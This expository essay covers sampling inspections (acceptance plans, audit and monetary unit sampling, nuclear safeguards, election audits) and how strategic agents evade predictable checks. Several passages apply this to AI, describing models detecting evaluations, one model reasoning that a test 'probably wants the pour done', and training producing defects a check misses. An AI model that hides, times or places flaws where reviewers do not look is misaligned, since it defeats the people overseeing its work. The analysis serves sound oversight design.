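# Spot-checking strategic agents versus sampling for random defects

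## Two reasons to check a sample of someone's work

Someone who has to vouch for a large amount of work can rarely inspect all of it. A tax office audits a small share of the returns it receives, and a factory tests a few parts from each batch. Much of the theory of such checks comes from manufacturing. The US military applied it to bullets during World War II, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. Testing a bullet meant firing it, so testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none could have led to malfunctions in battle.

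A checker may sample someone's work to find out about accidental defects, which occur regardless of the check, or to deal with someone who may be working around it. Whether a bullet is a dud doesn't depend on which bullets the inspector fires, but a taxpayer who knows how the tax office picks returns can put a doubtful deduction where nobody looks. Statisticians who design sampling plans mostly treat flaws as accidents, while game theorists who study inspection treat them as choices.

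Suppose an agent, such as a translation agency or an AI system, delivers 10,000 documents, of which 100 are defective, and a reviewer has time to read 300. If she picks the 300 at random, each has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that she sees no defects is about 0.99^300, or 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of learning that something is wrong.

Now suppose she always reads the first 300 documents, and the agent knows it. The agent can put all 100 defects after document 300 and pass every time. Her chance of missing them all rises from 5% to 100%, even though her workload and the number of defects are the same. The agent would also pass every time with 5,000 defects in the unread part.

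### The basic terms

The *lot* is the whole set of items the checker wants to draw a conclusion about, here the 10,000 documents. A *defect* is an item that fails the standard, whether by accident or on purpose. The definition covers both because the checker usually doesn't know the cause.

A *checking rule* decides which items the checker examines, when and how. Examples are "read the first 300", "read 300 at random" and "read whatever looks odd". A rule can also be a list of probabilities. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't verify every claim, so its rule assigns each level of declared assets a probability of an audit.

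*Random selection* means choosing items by a chance draw that nobody can foresee or influence. Whether a selection is random depends on how the reviewer chooses, not on how the defects arose. She can draw at random from a lot in which somebody placed every defect deliberately, and she can choose non-randomly, say by reading the first 300 documents, from a lot whose defects are accidental. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010), in its rules on sampling plans, calls for each unit in the lot to have an equal chance of selection and warns that haphazard choice generally won't achieve this. A reviewer who pulls out whatever catches her eye has habits that an agent can learn. Equal chances aren't quite enough against an agent who responds, which is why the definition also requires that nobody can foresee the draw. If the reviewer makes a fair draw on Monday and the agent sees the list before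 finishing the work on Tuesday, the check is worthless even though every document had an equal chance of selection.

A *strategic agent* is one whose choice of whether, where or when to produce defects depends on the checking rule. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, trace the idea to the study of machine breakdowns, starting with a model by Derman in which a unit fails after a random period and someone has to schedule inspections to detect the failure. Diamond later replaced the unit with an operator who chooses the moment himself. In Rothenstein and Zamir's version, the operator runs a plant that may start polluting, and an inspector gets one visit. Checking whether the plant has broken the rules still looks like a statistical test, but the answer now depends on a choice the operator makes with the inspector in mind, rather than on what they call a "state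 of nature".

*Adaptation* is any change that the checking rule causes in the defects, whether through deliberate choice or through training and selection. The term covers more than strategy because if developers train an AI system on a reward for passing a check, the defects that survive may be the ones the check misses, even if nobody planned it.

### Three purposes of a check

A checker may want to estimate the defect rate, catch defects before they do harm, or deter the agent from producing them. These aims are easy to confuse because the same check can serve all three, though seldom equally well.

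One reason to check a sample is to estimate the defect rate of the whole lot. If the reviewer draws her 300 documents at random and finds 3 defects, her best estimate for the lot is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which is rough but usable. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does the same on a larger scale in its National Research Program, which audits randomly selected taxpayers. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office inside the IRS, the results help the agency estimate the "tax gap" (tax owed but not paid on time) and improve the formulas it uses to pick other returns for audit.

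The same 300 readings are nearly useless for catching defects. On average the reviewer finds 3 of the 100, and the other 97 go out. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) divides the expected number of errors that escape review by the expected number of all errors, and aims to keep that ratio under a chosen limit while reviewing as few decisions as possible. The reviewer's ratio is 0.97, and she would have to read 9,000 documents at random to bring it down to 0.10. A checker who wants to catch individual defects therefore looks where she expects them, and the method in *Selective Auditing* uses a confidence score for each decision to identify where to look. The IRS likewise directs its ordinary audits to returns with a relatively high likelihood of error. Its researchers therefore need statistical controls for bias before they can add those audits to the random ones,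 as the IRS (2022) noted in a set of conference abstracts.

The reviewer may instead be able to send back the whole lot. If she rejects all 10,000 documents after finding even one defect in a random sample of 300, she will stop this lot 95% of the time. Acceptance sampling also decides about whole lots. According to NIST, its main purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate the lot's quality.

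Checks can deter only people who can change their behavior in response. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, says an inspector's first aim is to deter illegal activity, and the second is to detect any that still occurs with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Deterrence is hard to measure because an inspector who deters everyone finds nothing, but the effect can be large. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, a working paper, Plumley, Rodriguez and Grana (2024) estimate that for tax years 2006 to 2014, each dollar the IRS spent on enforcing individual income tax brought in about $3 directly and another $10 to $13 from people who mostly weren't audited themselves. Earlier estimates of this indirect effect range from two to eleven times the direct revenue, and a couple of studies found only mixed evidence for it, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

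The two reasons can even require opposite changes in sample size. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one defect has to read about 300 documents if 1% are defective, and about 600 if 0.5% are. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* treats the case where deterrence is the main concern, in which the optimal sample shrinks as the target rate falls.

The bullet example involves both reasons for checking, because the company that makes the bullets can respond to inspection. Harold Dodge, who popularized acceptance sampling with Harry Romig, wrote in 1942 that the system also encouraged producers to control their own processes, because inspectors checked more strictly where quality was worse.

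### Four ways an agent can adapt

An agent can change how many defects it produces. In the model of Das and colleagues, a claimant who misreports expects to gain the payment minus the penalty times the probability of an audit. If the payment is $1,000 and the penalty is $5,000, lying is better than getting nothing only when that probability is below 20%. Above 20%, all such claimants in the model stop lying at once. Real claimants presumably differ in their willingness to take risks and in how well they know the odds.

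A strategic agent can change *where* it puts defects, as the agent with the 10,000 documents did. Tax returns are a less clear-cut example. The largest part of underreported tax comes from income about which the IRS gets little or no information from third parties, such as the income of sole proprietors. Some of this is surely people cheating where the IRS can't see, but people who keep their own books also make more honest mistakes than people whose employer sends in the figures, so the location of defects isn't enough to tell whether anyone chose it.

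A strategic agent can change when it produces defects. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game, due to Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods and the other side can count the visits. After the last visit, the other side can commit a violation without being caught. Similarly, if the polluter in Rothenstein and Zamir's model knew the time of the single visit, he could start polluting just after it.

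The agent can also hide its defects better, so that a reviewer who opens the right document at the right time still sees nothing wrong. An agent that expects a quick read might replace a missing source with an invented one, with a plausible journal and page range. The document is as defective as before, but the reviewer now has to look up the source to find out.

Random selection counters placement, because no position in the lot is safer than any other. It helps much less against hiding. In the example, a reviewer who recognizes only half of the defective documents she reads would find nothing wrong about 22% of the time, even if she drew her 300 documents at random.

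### Would the defects have been the same under another rule?

Everything so far depends on whether the agent would produce different defects under a different checking rule. Write *D*(*r*) for the set of defects that the agent produces under rule *r*. If *D*(*r*) is the same for every rule, the checker can treat the defects in the lot as fixed, choose a rule for its cost and precision, and use ordinary probability to calculate her chance of missing them. If *D*(*r*) changes with *r*, a calculation that holds the defects fixed while comparing two rules gives the wrong answer, possibly by as much as the difference between 5% and 100%.

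Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019), in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, make roughly this distinction for accounting. They find it reasonable to assume that an audit won't affect a client's behaviour when the problem is an accounting mistake, but naive to assume the same of fraud. This seems right as a rule of thumb for companies, but intent and adaptation don't always occur together. A tired translator makes more mistakes late in a long batch, so her defects cluster after document 300, just as a cheat's would. She isn't adapting, since she would have made the same mistakes under any checking rule. A forger who has never heard of the review acts on purpose but doesn't adapt to it either. A model trained against a check may adapt to it without intending anything.

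This makes the question hard to answer from one check. Avenhaus mentions passengers who own a monthly ticket but have left it at home. A tram inspector can't tell them from fare dodgers, because neither group can show a ticket. The two groups would behave differently if the transport company stopped inspecting, but no inspector would then be there to observe the difference.

Varying the checking rule and watching the defects can help show whether an agent is responding to the checks. The reviewer could announce that she will read the first 300 documents. After reading them, she could draw another 300 from the rest without warning. A clean first batch and a 1% defect rate in the surprise batch would suggest that the agent had responded to the announcement, though she'd have to rule out fatigue, for instance by announcing a different block next time. Budget cuts created a cruder version of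 this experiment among American taxpayers. Audit rates fell in the years Plumley and colleagues studied, and misreporting rose on certain lines of the return. The effect was stronger on lines that auditors typically target than on those that the IRS checks by automated matching. That difference is persuasive evidence that taxpayers were responding to the fall in audits, since a general decline in honesty would more likely have shown up on both.

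### Why AI output makes the question pressing

One reason to check only a sample is the volume of work. Reviewers used to keep up with programmers because reading code was faster than writing it. The engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* that an AI agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, while people read no faster than before. In a 2026 report by LeadDev, a publication for software engineering leaders, 57% of organizations still required manual review of all AI-generated code. But in a YouGov survey of Australian organizations that use generative AI, paid for by the software company Figma, more than a quarter of businesses admitted that AI-generated work reaches customers unchecked, according to Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers*. Reviewers can instead check a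 sample, but to choose it they need some idea of how the defects got there.

The other reason is that AI models can often tell when someone is checking. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts of safety and capability tests mixed with transcripts of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. A model may have this ability without acting on it.

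Whether models do act on it is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. That looks like adaptation, but the most blatant hazards may also make a model both suspicious and careful. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model went ahead with a pour after reasoning that it was probably in a simulated test, that refusing might be the correct answer, and that the test "probably wants the pour done".

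Experiments that directly edit a model's reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions, and Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organization that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the organization considered its own results unreliable.

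## Sampling for random defects: acceptance plans and audit samples

The theory of checking for accidental defects grew out of the American telephone system of the 1920s. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on quality control, Harold Dodge joined Western Electric, which made AT&T's equipment, and wondered how many items in a large lot an inspector had to check. Dodge and Romig (1929) published an answer in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, which aimed to protect the buyer from bad lots at the lowest inspection cost. The Bell companies had relied on the method for years by the time Dodge and Romig (1941) printed their full tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*.

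In 1942 the two men completed a set of tables for US Army Ordnance, and after the war the military developed this work into a standard called MIL-STD-105. Its last full version was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department cancelled it in February 1995 and referred buyers to civilian standards, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995). The international successor is ISO 2859-1. Its third and current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. Vandenbemden (2026) reports in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* that the American successor, Z1.4, is due for a matching revision. ISO recommends the method for maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as for manufactured parts, so a lot can also be a set of documents.

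### Two risks and two quality levels

In the simplest plan, the inspector draws *n* items at random and accepts the lot if at most *c* of them are defective. She might reject a good lot or accept a bad one, and she has to define "good" and "bad" before she can calculate the probability of either error.

The *acceptable quality level* (AQL) is the highest average defect rate that the buyer finds satisfactory over a continuing series of lots. The *producer's risk* is the probability that the plan rejects a lot at that rate. The *lot tolerance percent defective* (LTPD) is a defect rate that the buyer wants the plan to reject, and the *consumer's risk* is the probability that the plan accepts a lot at that rate. The usual values are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. The Department of Defense stated that an AQL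 gives a supplier no right to supply any defective unit.

Many pairs of *n* and *c* produce the same consumer's risk, so Dodge and Romig chose the pair that required the least inspection on average. In their example the lots contain 1,000 pieces, the LTPD is 3%, the consumer's risk is 10%, and the factory's usual defect rate is 0.45%. When a sample fails, inspectors check the rest of the lot. An inspector who checks 75 pieces and tolerates no defects rejects 29% of lots with the usual defect rate and inspects an average of 340 pieces per lot. If she checks 170 and tolerates two defects, she rejects only 4% and averages 205. Still larger samples add more checking than they save. Buyers nevertheless often insisted on *c* = 0, because of what the textbook *Statistical Quality Control* calls the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect lot.

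### A plan worked in full

Take *n* = 80 and *c* = 2, which is what the military tables prescribe for lots of 501 to 1,200 items at an AQL of 1%. If a share *p* of a large lot is defective, each draw has a probability *p* of hitting a defect. The lot passes if the sample contains zero, one or two defects, so

P(accept) = (1 − *p*)^80 + 80*p*(1 − *p*)^79 + 3,160*p*²(1 − *p*)^78,

where 3,160 is the number of ways to pick two items out of 80. At a defect rate of 1%, the three terms are 0.448, 0.362 and 0.144. They add up to about 0.95, so the producer's risk is about 5%. At 6.5% they are 0.005, 0.026 and 0.071, and the lot passes about 10% of the time. The plan therefore has an LTPD of about 6.5% at the usual consumer's risk. (The formula is a slight approximation, because each draw changes what is left in the lot. A lot of 1,000 items with exactly 10 defects passes 96% of the time.)

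The same formula gives the chance of acceptance at any defect rate. The right-hand column below is for a stricter plan that allows only one defect in the 80.

| Defect rate | Accept with at most 2 defects | Accept with at most 1 defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 95% | 81% |
| 2% | 78% | 52% |
| 3% | 57% | 30% |
| 4% | 37% | 17% |
| 6.5% | 10% | 3% |

The middle column, plotted against the defect rate, is the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. It starts at 100% for a flawless lot and falls as the defect rate rises. A buyer would like it to drop straight to zero at the AQL, but only full inspection achieves that. With a sample of 80 items, the curve falls gradually. The plan distinguishes a 1% defect rate from 6.5% fairly well but from 2% badly, since a lot with twice the acceptable rate still passes almost four times out of five. A lot with a defect rate of about 3.3%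 has an even chance of passing.

The protection a sample gives depends on how many items are checked and hardly at all on the size of the lot. Before these methods spread, companies often checked a fixed share of each lot, say 10%, and rejected the lot if they found any defect. *Statistical Quality Control* calculates that under this rule a lot with 4% defects passes 81% of the time if it contains 50 items, but less than 2% of the time if it contains 1,000. A producer at that quality level would have a strong motive to deliver in lots of 50. A fixed sample of 20 items gives nearly the same protection for lots of 100, 200 or 1,000.

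The curve gives the probability that a lot with defect rate *p* passes. It doesn't give the quality of the lots that pass, which depends on what the supplier sends. Suppose a steady process makes 4% defective items, and an inspector checks 5 from each lot of 50 and accepts the lot if all five are good. The same textbook calculates that she rejects 18.5% of the lots, and the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective. The improvement comes entirely from the five items she checked, which are all good in an accepted lot. The other 45 are 4% defective on average, which makes 1.8 defects in 50, or 3.6%.

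When every lot comes from the same steady process, a sample adds no information about the rest of the lot beyond what the inspector could get from the process average. Rejecting a lot is useful when lots differ, for instance because one came from a bad batch of raw material. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, presents the Dodge-Romig model as one with a binomial prior, which amounts to a single defect rate for the whole process, and then works out what changes when the prior is a mixture of binomials, so that the rate varies between lots.

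### Switching rules

A buyer who receives many lots from one supplier can also use the supplier's record. Under the Department of Defense's 1989 rules, inspection starts at a normal level. If two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the inspector moves to tightened inspection, which for the plan above means allowing one defect instead of two. Normal inspection resumes after five accepted lots in a row. If five lots fail under tightened inspection before then, sampling stops until the supplier has corrected the problem.

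The inspector may move to reduced inspection after ten accepted lots with few enough defects in the samples, provided that production is steady. A single rejected lot or any irregularity in production ends reduced inspection. The 2026 edition of ISO's standard also lets the buyer skip inspection of randomly chosen lots entirely if the supplier and the product qualify.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a formula, from 1967 work by Stephens and Larson, for the long-run effect of switching between normal and tightened inspection. Under the plan above, a supplier with 1% defects spends about 94% of the time on normal inspection, and about 94% of its lots pass. A supplier with 3% defects would spend 99% of the time on tightened inspection, and only 31% of its lots would pass, compared with 57% if inspection always stayed normal. In practice, it would leave tightened inspection after about seven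 lots, when it had five failures. The switching rules make the curve steeper without a larger sample.

The formula behind these figures uses the same *p* for every lot. Ten clean samples are good evidence about the eleventh lot if *p* really is constant, but they may be very weak evidence if *p* can change, and by then the inspector is checking less. *Attribute Sampling Plans* has an example in which reduced inspection cuts the sample from 125 items to 50. If a supplier who has qualified for that reduction then delivers a lot with 10% defects, the lot has a 43% chance of passing, compared with about 1% under normal inspection, although the defects in the sample would usually be enough to bring back normal inspection for the next lot. A broken machine could cause such a lot, and so could a supplier who has noticed the lighter checks. The Department of Defense acknowledged the assumption of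 a constant *p*, describing its method as one for lots from "a stable environment".

The designers of these rules expected suppliers to respond to them, as Dodge's 1942 remark shows, and ISO still describes the purpose of its standard as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer. But they expected suppliers to improve the whole process, and the calculations do not account for a supplier who keeps two processes and chooses when to use each.

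### Audit samples

Company auditors have much the same problem, except that their defects are measured in dollars. Their rules are in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530, which individual countries adopt with small changes. The UK version is *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council, the country's audit regulator. In August 2026, the IAASB, the international board behind the standard, sought comment on revisions to three related standards in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, but not on changes to ISA 530.

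When an auditor tests one of a company's controls, such as the rule that a manager signs every large payment, she counts the payments without a signature, which is close to acceptance sampling. When she tests the figures, she also needs to know how large the errors are, because ten errors of $5 matter less than one of $50,000. She sets a *tolerable misstatement*, an amount of error that she wants to be reasonably sure the account doesn't exceed. The consumer's risk is now the risk that she finds no material error when there is one. The FRC treats this as the more serious mistake because it can lead to a wrong audit opinion, while the opposite mistake mostly leads to extra work.

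Unlike an inspector who only accepts or rejects a lot, an auditor who tests figures has to *project* the errors, or estimate from the sample how much error the whole account contains. If the projected error exceeds the tolerable misstatement, the sample doesn't provide a reasonable basis for a conclusion. She may treat an error as an anomaly, or one-off, only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has made her highly certain that the rest of the account is free of it.

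### Sampling by the dollar

Since large invoices can contain large errors, auditors often give them a higher chance of selection. In *monetary unit sampling*, the auditor draws individual dollars instead of invoices and examines the invoice each dollar belongs to.

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $1,000,000, and the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement at $40,000. She has time for 100 selections, so the sampling interval is $10,000. She picks a random dollar from the first $10,000 and every 10,000th dollar after it, then selects the invoices containing those dollars. An invoice for $500 has a 5% chance of being selected, one for $5,000 has a 50% chance, and any invoice of $10,000 or more is certain to be selected.

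She finds two errors. The first is an invoice recorded at $5,000 that should be $4,000 (figures from an exercise in McGraw Hill's *Multiple Choice Quiz*). It is overstated by 20%, which auditors call the *tainting*. The invoice represents an interval of $10,000, so the projected error is 20% of $10,000, or $2,000. Dividing the $1,000 error by the invoice's 50% chance of selection gives the same answer. The second is an invoice recorded at $12,000 that should be $9,000. That invoice was certain to be selected, so it represents only itself and adds just its own $3,000 error. Her best estimate of the total error is $5,000.

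That is far below $40,000, but she also has to allow for errors the sample may have missed. If 3% of the dollars in the account were wrong, or $30,000, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. Even a sample with no errors would therefore leave her with an upper limit of about $30,000 at 95% confidence. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, part of a manual for audit software, calls this allowance "basic precision". By the standard method, the partly wrong $5,000 invoice raises the limit to about $33,500, and the $3,000 error raises it to $36,500, which is still low enough for her to accept the balance.

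Suppose she also finds a $500 invoice for a sale that never took place. Its tainting is 100%, so the error projects to $10,000. An invoice of that size had only one chance in 20 of being selected, so there are probably more like it. Her best estimate rises to $15,000, still well below the tolerable amount, but the upper limit rises to about $53,500. She would have to test more invoices or ask management to investigate.

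When auditors select items by recorded value, an invoice recorded at too low a value is less likely to be selected than it should be, and a debt left out of the books can't be selected at all. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* therefore recommends the method for accounts with few errors, most of them overstatements.

### What the calculations assume

The mathematics needs the following assumptions, and the probabilities above are wrong without them.

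1. The draw is random, with a known chance for every item. Dodge and Romig describe numbered chips in a mixing bowl. An auditor who takes every 50th invoice has to make sure that the books have no pattern with the same spacing, as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) points out.
2. The lot is complete. The inspector can't draw an item that isn't on her list. Auditors have to obtain evidence that nothing is missing, and if they can't test a selected item, for example because the company has lost the paperwork, they count it as an error. A company therefore gains nothing by losing the awkward files.
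3. The items stay as they are between the draw and the check.
4. The inspector recognizes every defect she examines, or at least knows how many she misses. Dodge and Romig assumed that she never overlooks one. If she recognizes only half, a lot with 6.5% defects passes the plan above 52% of the time instead of 10%. The new ISO edition has a clause on inspection errors.

One more assumption is necessary for the switching rules and for skipping lots, though not for the verdict on a single lot.

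5. The defect rate stays the same from lot to lot, or changes slowly enough for the record to show it.

The rest are habits of use. The probabilities hold without them, although the results may be less useful.

6. Each lot is uniform. Dodge and Romig advise against mixing batches from different materials or methods. A random sample from a mixed lot still gives the right chance of acceptance, but an average of 1% may then conceal one terrible batch.
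7. The risks are 5% and 10%. Dodge and Romig settled on 10% for the consumer because it had proved the most useful value in practice. A buyer with more to lose can choose a lower one.
8. All defects count the same. The formula doesn't distinguish a scratch from a fault that could kill somebody, so the Department of Defense sorted defects into critical, major and minor ones and let buyers set a separate AQL for each. Dodge and Romig thought that vital characteristics might not be suitable for sampling at all.
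9. The defects are accidents. For one lot and one random draw, the formula contains the number of defects and nothing about their cause, so it also covers defects that somebody put there on purpose. The FRC reminds auditors that the errors they find may be intentional. Once the inspector relies on a supplier's record, however, the cause matters, because a supplier who chooses when to produce defects can build up a good record first.

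## What random selection guarantees when defects are placed on purpose

Once a lot is finished, random sampling works against deliberate defects as well as accidental ones, because only the draw has to be random, not the position of the defects.

Election audits depend on this guarantee. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) lists programming errors, pollworkers' mistakes and deliberate fraud among the reasons a reported result can be wrong. The auditors don't need to know which of these they are looking for.

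### Why the location drops out

A reviewer who picks two documents at random from a lot of five can draw ten different pairs. If documents 1 and 2 are defective, three of the pairs include neither (3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5). If the agent moves the defects to documents 4 and 5, three other pairs miss them. The reviewer's chance of missing both defects is 30% either way.

The same count works for any lot. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* items out of *N*. A fair draw makes all C(*N*, *n*) samples equally likely. A sample that misses all *d* defects consists entirely of sound items, and there are *N* − *d* of those, so

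P(miss all) = C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

The hypergeometric formula for the probability of drawing no defects depends on the number of defects but not their positions, so an agent gains nothing by putting them all after document 300. For the 10,000 documents with 100 defects and 300 random readings, the probability is 4.7%, close to the earlier estimate of 5%.

The reviewer can't do better with another rule that checks *n* items, at least if the agent knows the rule. Averaged over all the ways to place *d* defects, every such rule has the same chance of missing them as given above. A rule that does better against some placements must therefore do worse against others, and the agent will choose one of those.

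The formula requires every possible *set* of *n* documents to be equally likely, so giving each document an equal chance of selection isn't enough. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes random sampling from systematic sampling, in which the inspector takes items at a fixed interval. Suppose the reviewer picks a random starting point among the first ten of 1,000 documents and reads every tenth document from there. Each document has a 10% chance of selection. But if the agent knows the interval and places ten defects exactly ten documents apart, the reviewer will find either all of them or none, and she will find none 90% of the time. With a simple random sample of 100 documents, she would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

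### How many items to check

The hypergeometric formula is awkward to solve for *n*, but there is a good shortcut. Each defect escapes the draw with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If the escapes were independent, all *d* defects would escape with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Set this equal to *b*, the non-detection probability the checker is willing to accept, and solve:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)).

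Nuclear inspectors use this formula to check that governments haven't diverted material to weapons. In its safeguards manual, the IAEA (1982) derives it from the hypergeometric distribution and applies it to a uranium plant with 12,000 containers of 20 kg each. The inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing. Taking that much would mean emptying 75 containers, so by the formula the inspectors need to check 470.

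For a lot of 1,000 items and a non-detection probability of 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes, rounded up:

| Defects in the lot | Items to check |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

The approximation slightly overestimates the number of checks needed. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

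With one defect, the formula reduces to *n* = *N*(1 − *b*), so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the lot. If an agent can reach its aim with a single item, the inspector must therefore check nearly everything to have that chance of catching it. Accepting a lower chance of detection reduces the number of checks only in proportion. In a lot of 1,000, a 50% chance of finding one defect still takes 500 checks, while a 50% chance of finding at least one of ten takes only 67. The IAEA's usual targets for the chance of detection are 20%, 50% and 90%.

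The table also shows why the rule of thumb from acceptance sampling, that lot size hardly matters, can mislead here. The rule holds for a given defect *rate*. If 1% of the items are defective, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one defect in a lot of 10,000 or 100,000. But an agent may need only ten defects, however large the lot is, and a 95% chance of finding at least one of those ten among 100,000 items takes about 25,900 checks. The checker therefore has to consider how many defects would be enough for the agent's purpose.

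Under the 1982 safeguards manual, planners assume that a diverter empties each container he touches, because he does best to falsify as few items as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when containers hold different amounts. The number he has to empty is then uncertain, and if he can pick the fullest ones, it is presumably smaller than the number calculated from the average amount.

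The thief could also spread the theft over several kinds of container. The plant in the manual has seven groups of items, and the inspectors calculate a separate sample for each, as if the whole 1,500 kg might come from that group. If he takes only a share *s* of the total from one group, the chance of missing him there rises from *b* to *b*^*s*. The shares add up to one, so multiplying these chances across the groups gives *b* again. The manual tests three ways of dividing the 1,500 kg. In the first, the inspectors would miss the theft in each of the two largest groups about 30% of the time, but they would miss it in every group only 4.4% of the time. In the other two, they would miss it in every group 4.9% and 4.3% of the time.

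This works because the inspectors check a larger share of the containers that hold more, about 4% of those with 20 kg and 1% of those with 5 kg, much as an auditor who samples by the dollar favors large invoices. The manual then solves the problem again as a game, in which the diverter picks the division that is hardest to detect and the inspectors prepare for it. The two largest samples change only from 470 and 475 to 479 and 477, because the random draw already ensures that the diverter gains nothing by choosing the location.

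### If the agent foresees the draw

These guarantees fail if the agent knows which items the reviewer will read, as they did when she always read the first 300 documents. She can then conclude from a clean sample only that the items she read are sound. If she finds defects, she still knows the lot contains at least that many.

The agent may also be able to predict only part of the selection. If the agent learns that the inspector never opens the 200 longest documents, a random sample of the other 800 still supports a conclusion about those 800, but none about the 200. Avenhaus notes that ticket checks on public transport aren't purely random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before the inspectors reach them.

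Someone who controls the draw doesn't need to predict it. Ohio prosecutors accused election workers in Cuyahoga County of secretly counting ballots before the official recount of the 2004 presidential election. According to Election Law @ Moritz (2007), the state claimed that the early count let the workers make the machines look accurate and avoid a full hand count. The blog Election Updates reported that the prosecutor didn't claim the workers had changed the outcome.

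*SOBA* (2011), a procedure for election audits, starts the random number generator from a value that observers help to choose, or that officials get by rolling ten-sided dice in public. This happens only once, so nobody can redraw until a convenient sample comes up. The program is public, so observers can reproduce the whole selection.

### If the agent changes items after the draw

An unpredictable draw is still useless if the agent learns the result in time to repair the selected items. In 2016, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained a confidential list of the audits that the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors, planned to inspect. They revised the paperwork for some of these audits after the firm had issued its reports, and its inspection results improved substantially, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle this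 matter and a separate one over cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

An inspector in this position can vouch only for the current state of the files she opened. She can't say that they were in order when the firm finished them, and she has learned nothing about the files she didn't open.

The remedy is to fix the contents of the lot before the inspectors choose what to check. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes how this can work at a uranium enrichment plant. Every day, the operator records what is on site in a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox", and keeps each cylinder on site for an agreed number of days. Inspectors arrive on random dates and compare the cylinders with that day's record. Cameras cover the period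 from the announcement of a visit until the inspectors get in. Two plants could still lend each other material so that the inspectors count it twice, which is why the IAEA sometimes inspects several sites at once.

It is harder to fix the contents of the lot before sampling when work arrives one piece at a time and the agent sees which pieces the reviewer takes. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) gives a simple attack. The agent submits numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5, and the sampler keeps each with a fixed probability. If the sampler keeps a number, the agent submits only larger numbers from then on; if not, it submits only smaller ones. Each new number is the midpoint of the range that remains. At the end, the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is a bad estimate of the stream's median even though every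 draw was fair.

The attack requires extremely long decimals. For questions with fewer possible answers, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a larger sample restores the guarantee. By their bound, a random sample of about 2,950 items is enough to estimate the share of defective ones to within five percentage points, with 95% probability, even if the agent watches the sample grow and reacts to it. That is several times the sample needed for a lot that is finished before sampling begins. If the reviewer only wants to catch at least one defect, she can make an independent random draw for each document as it arrives, because the agent then can't use earlier draws to predict the next one.

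Woodruff and Zhou (2026) write in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that the random choices in such cases are no longer independent of the data. They stress that this can happen without anyone intending it, for example when the users of a recommendation system react to what it shows them.

The lot also isn't fixed if nobody knows exactly what is in it. Election auditors draw from a list of how many ballots each batch contains. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), relative errors in these counts that are about as large as the margin of victory can void the guarantee of an efficient audit.

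### If the agent disguises the defects

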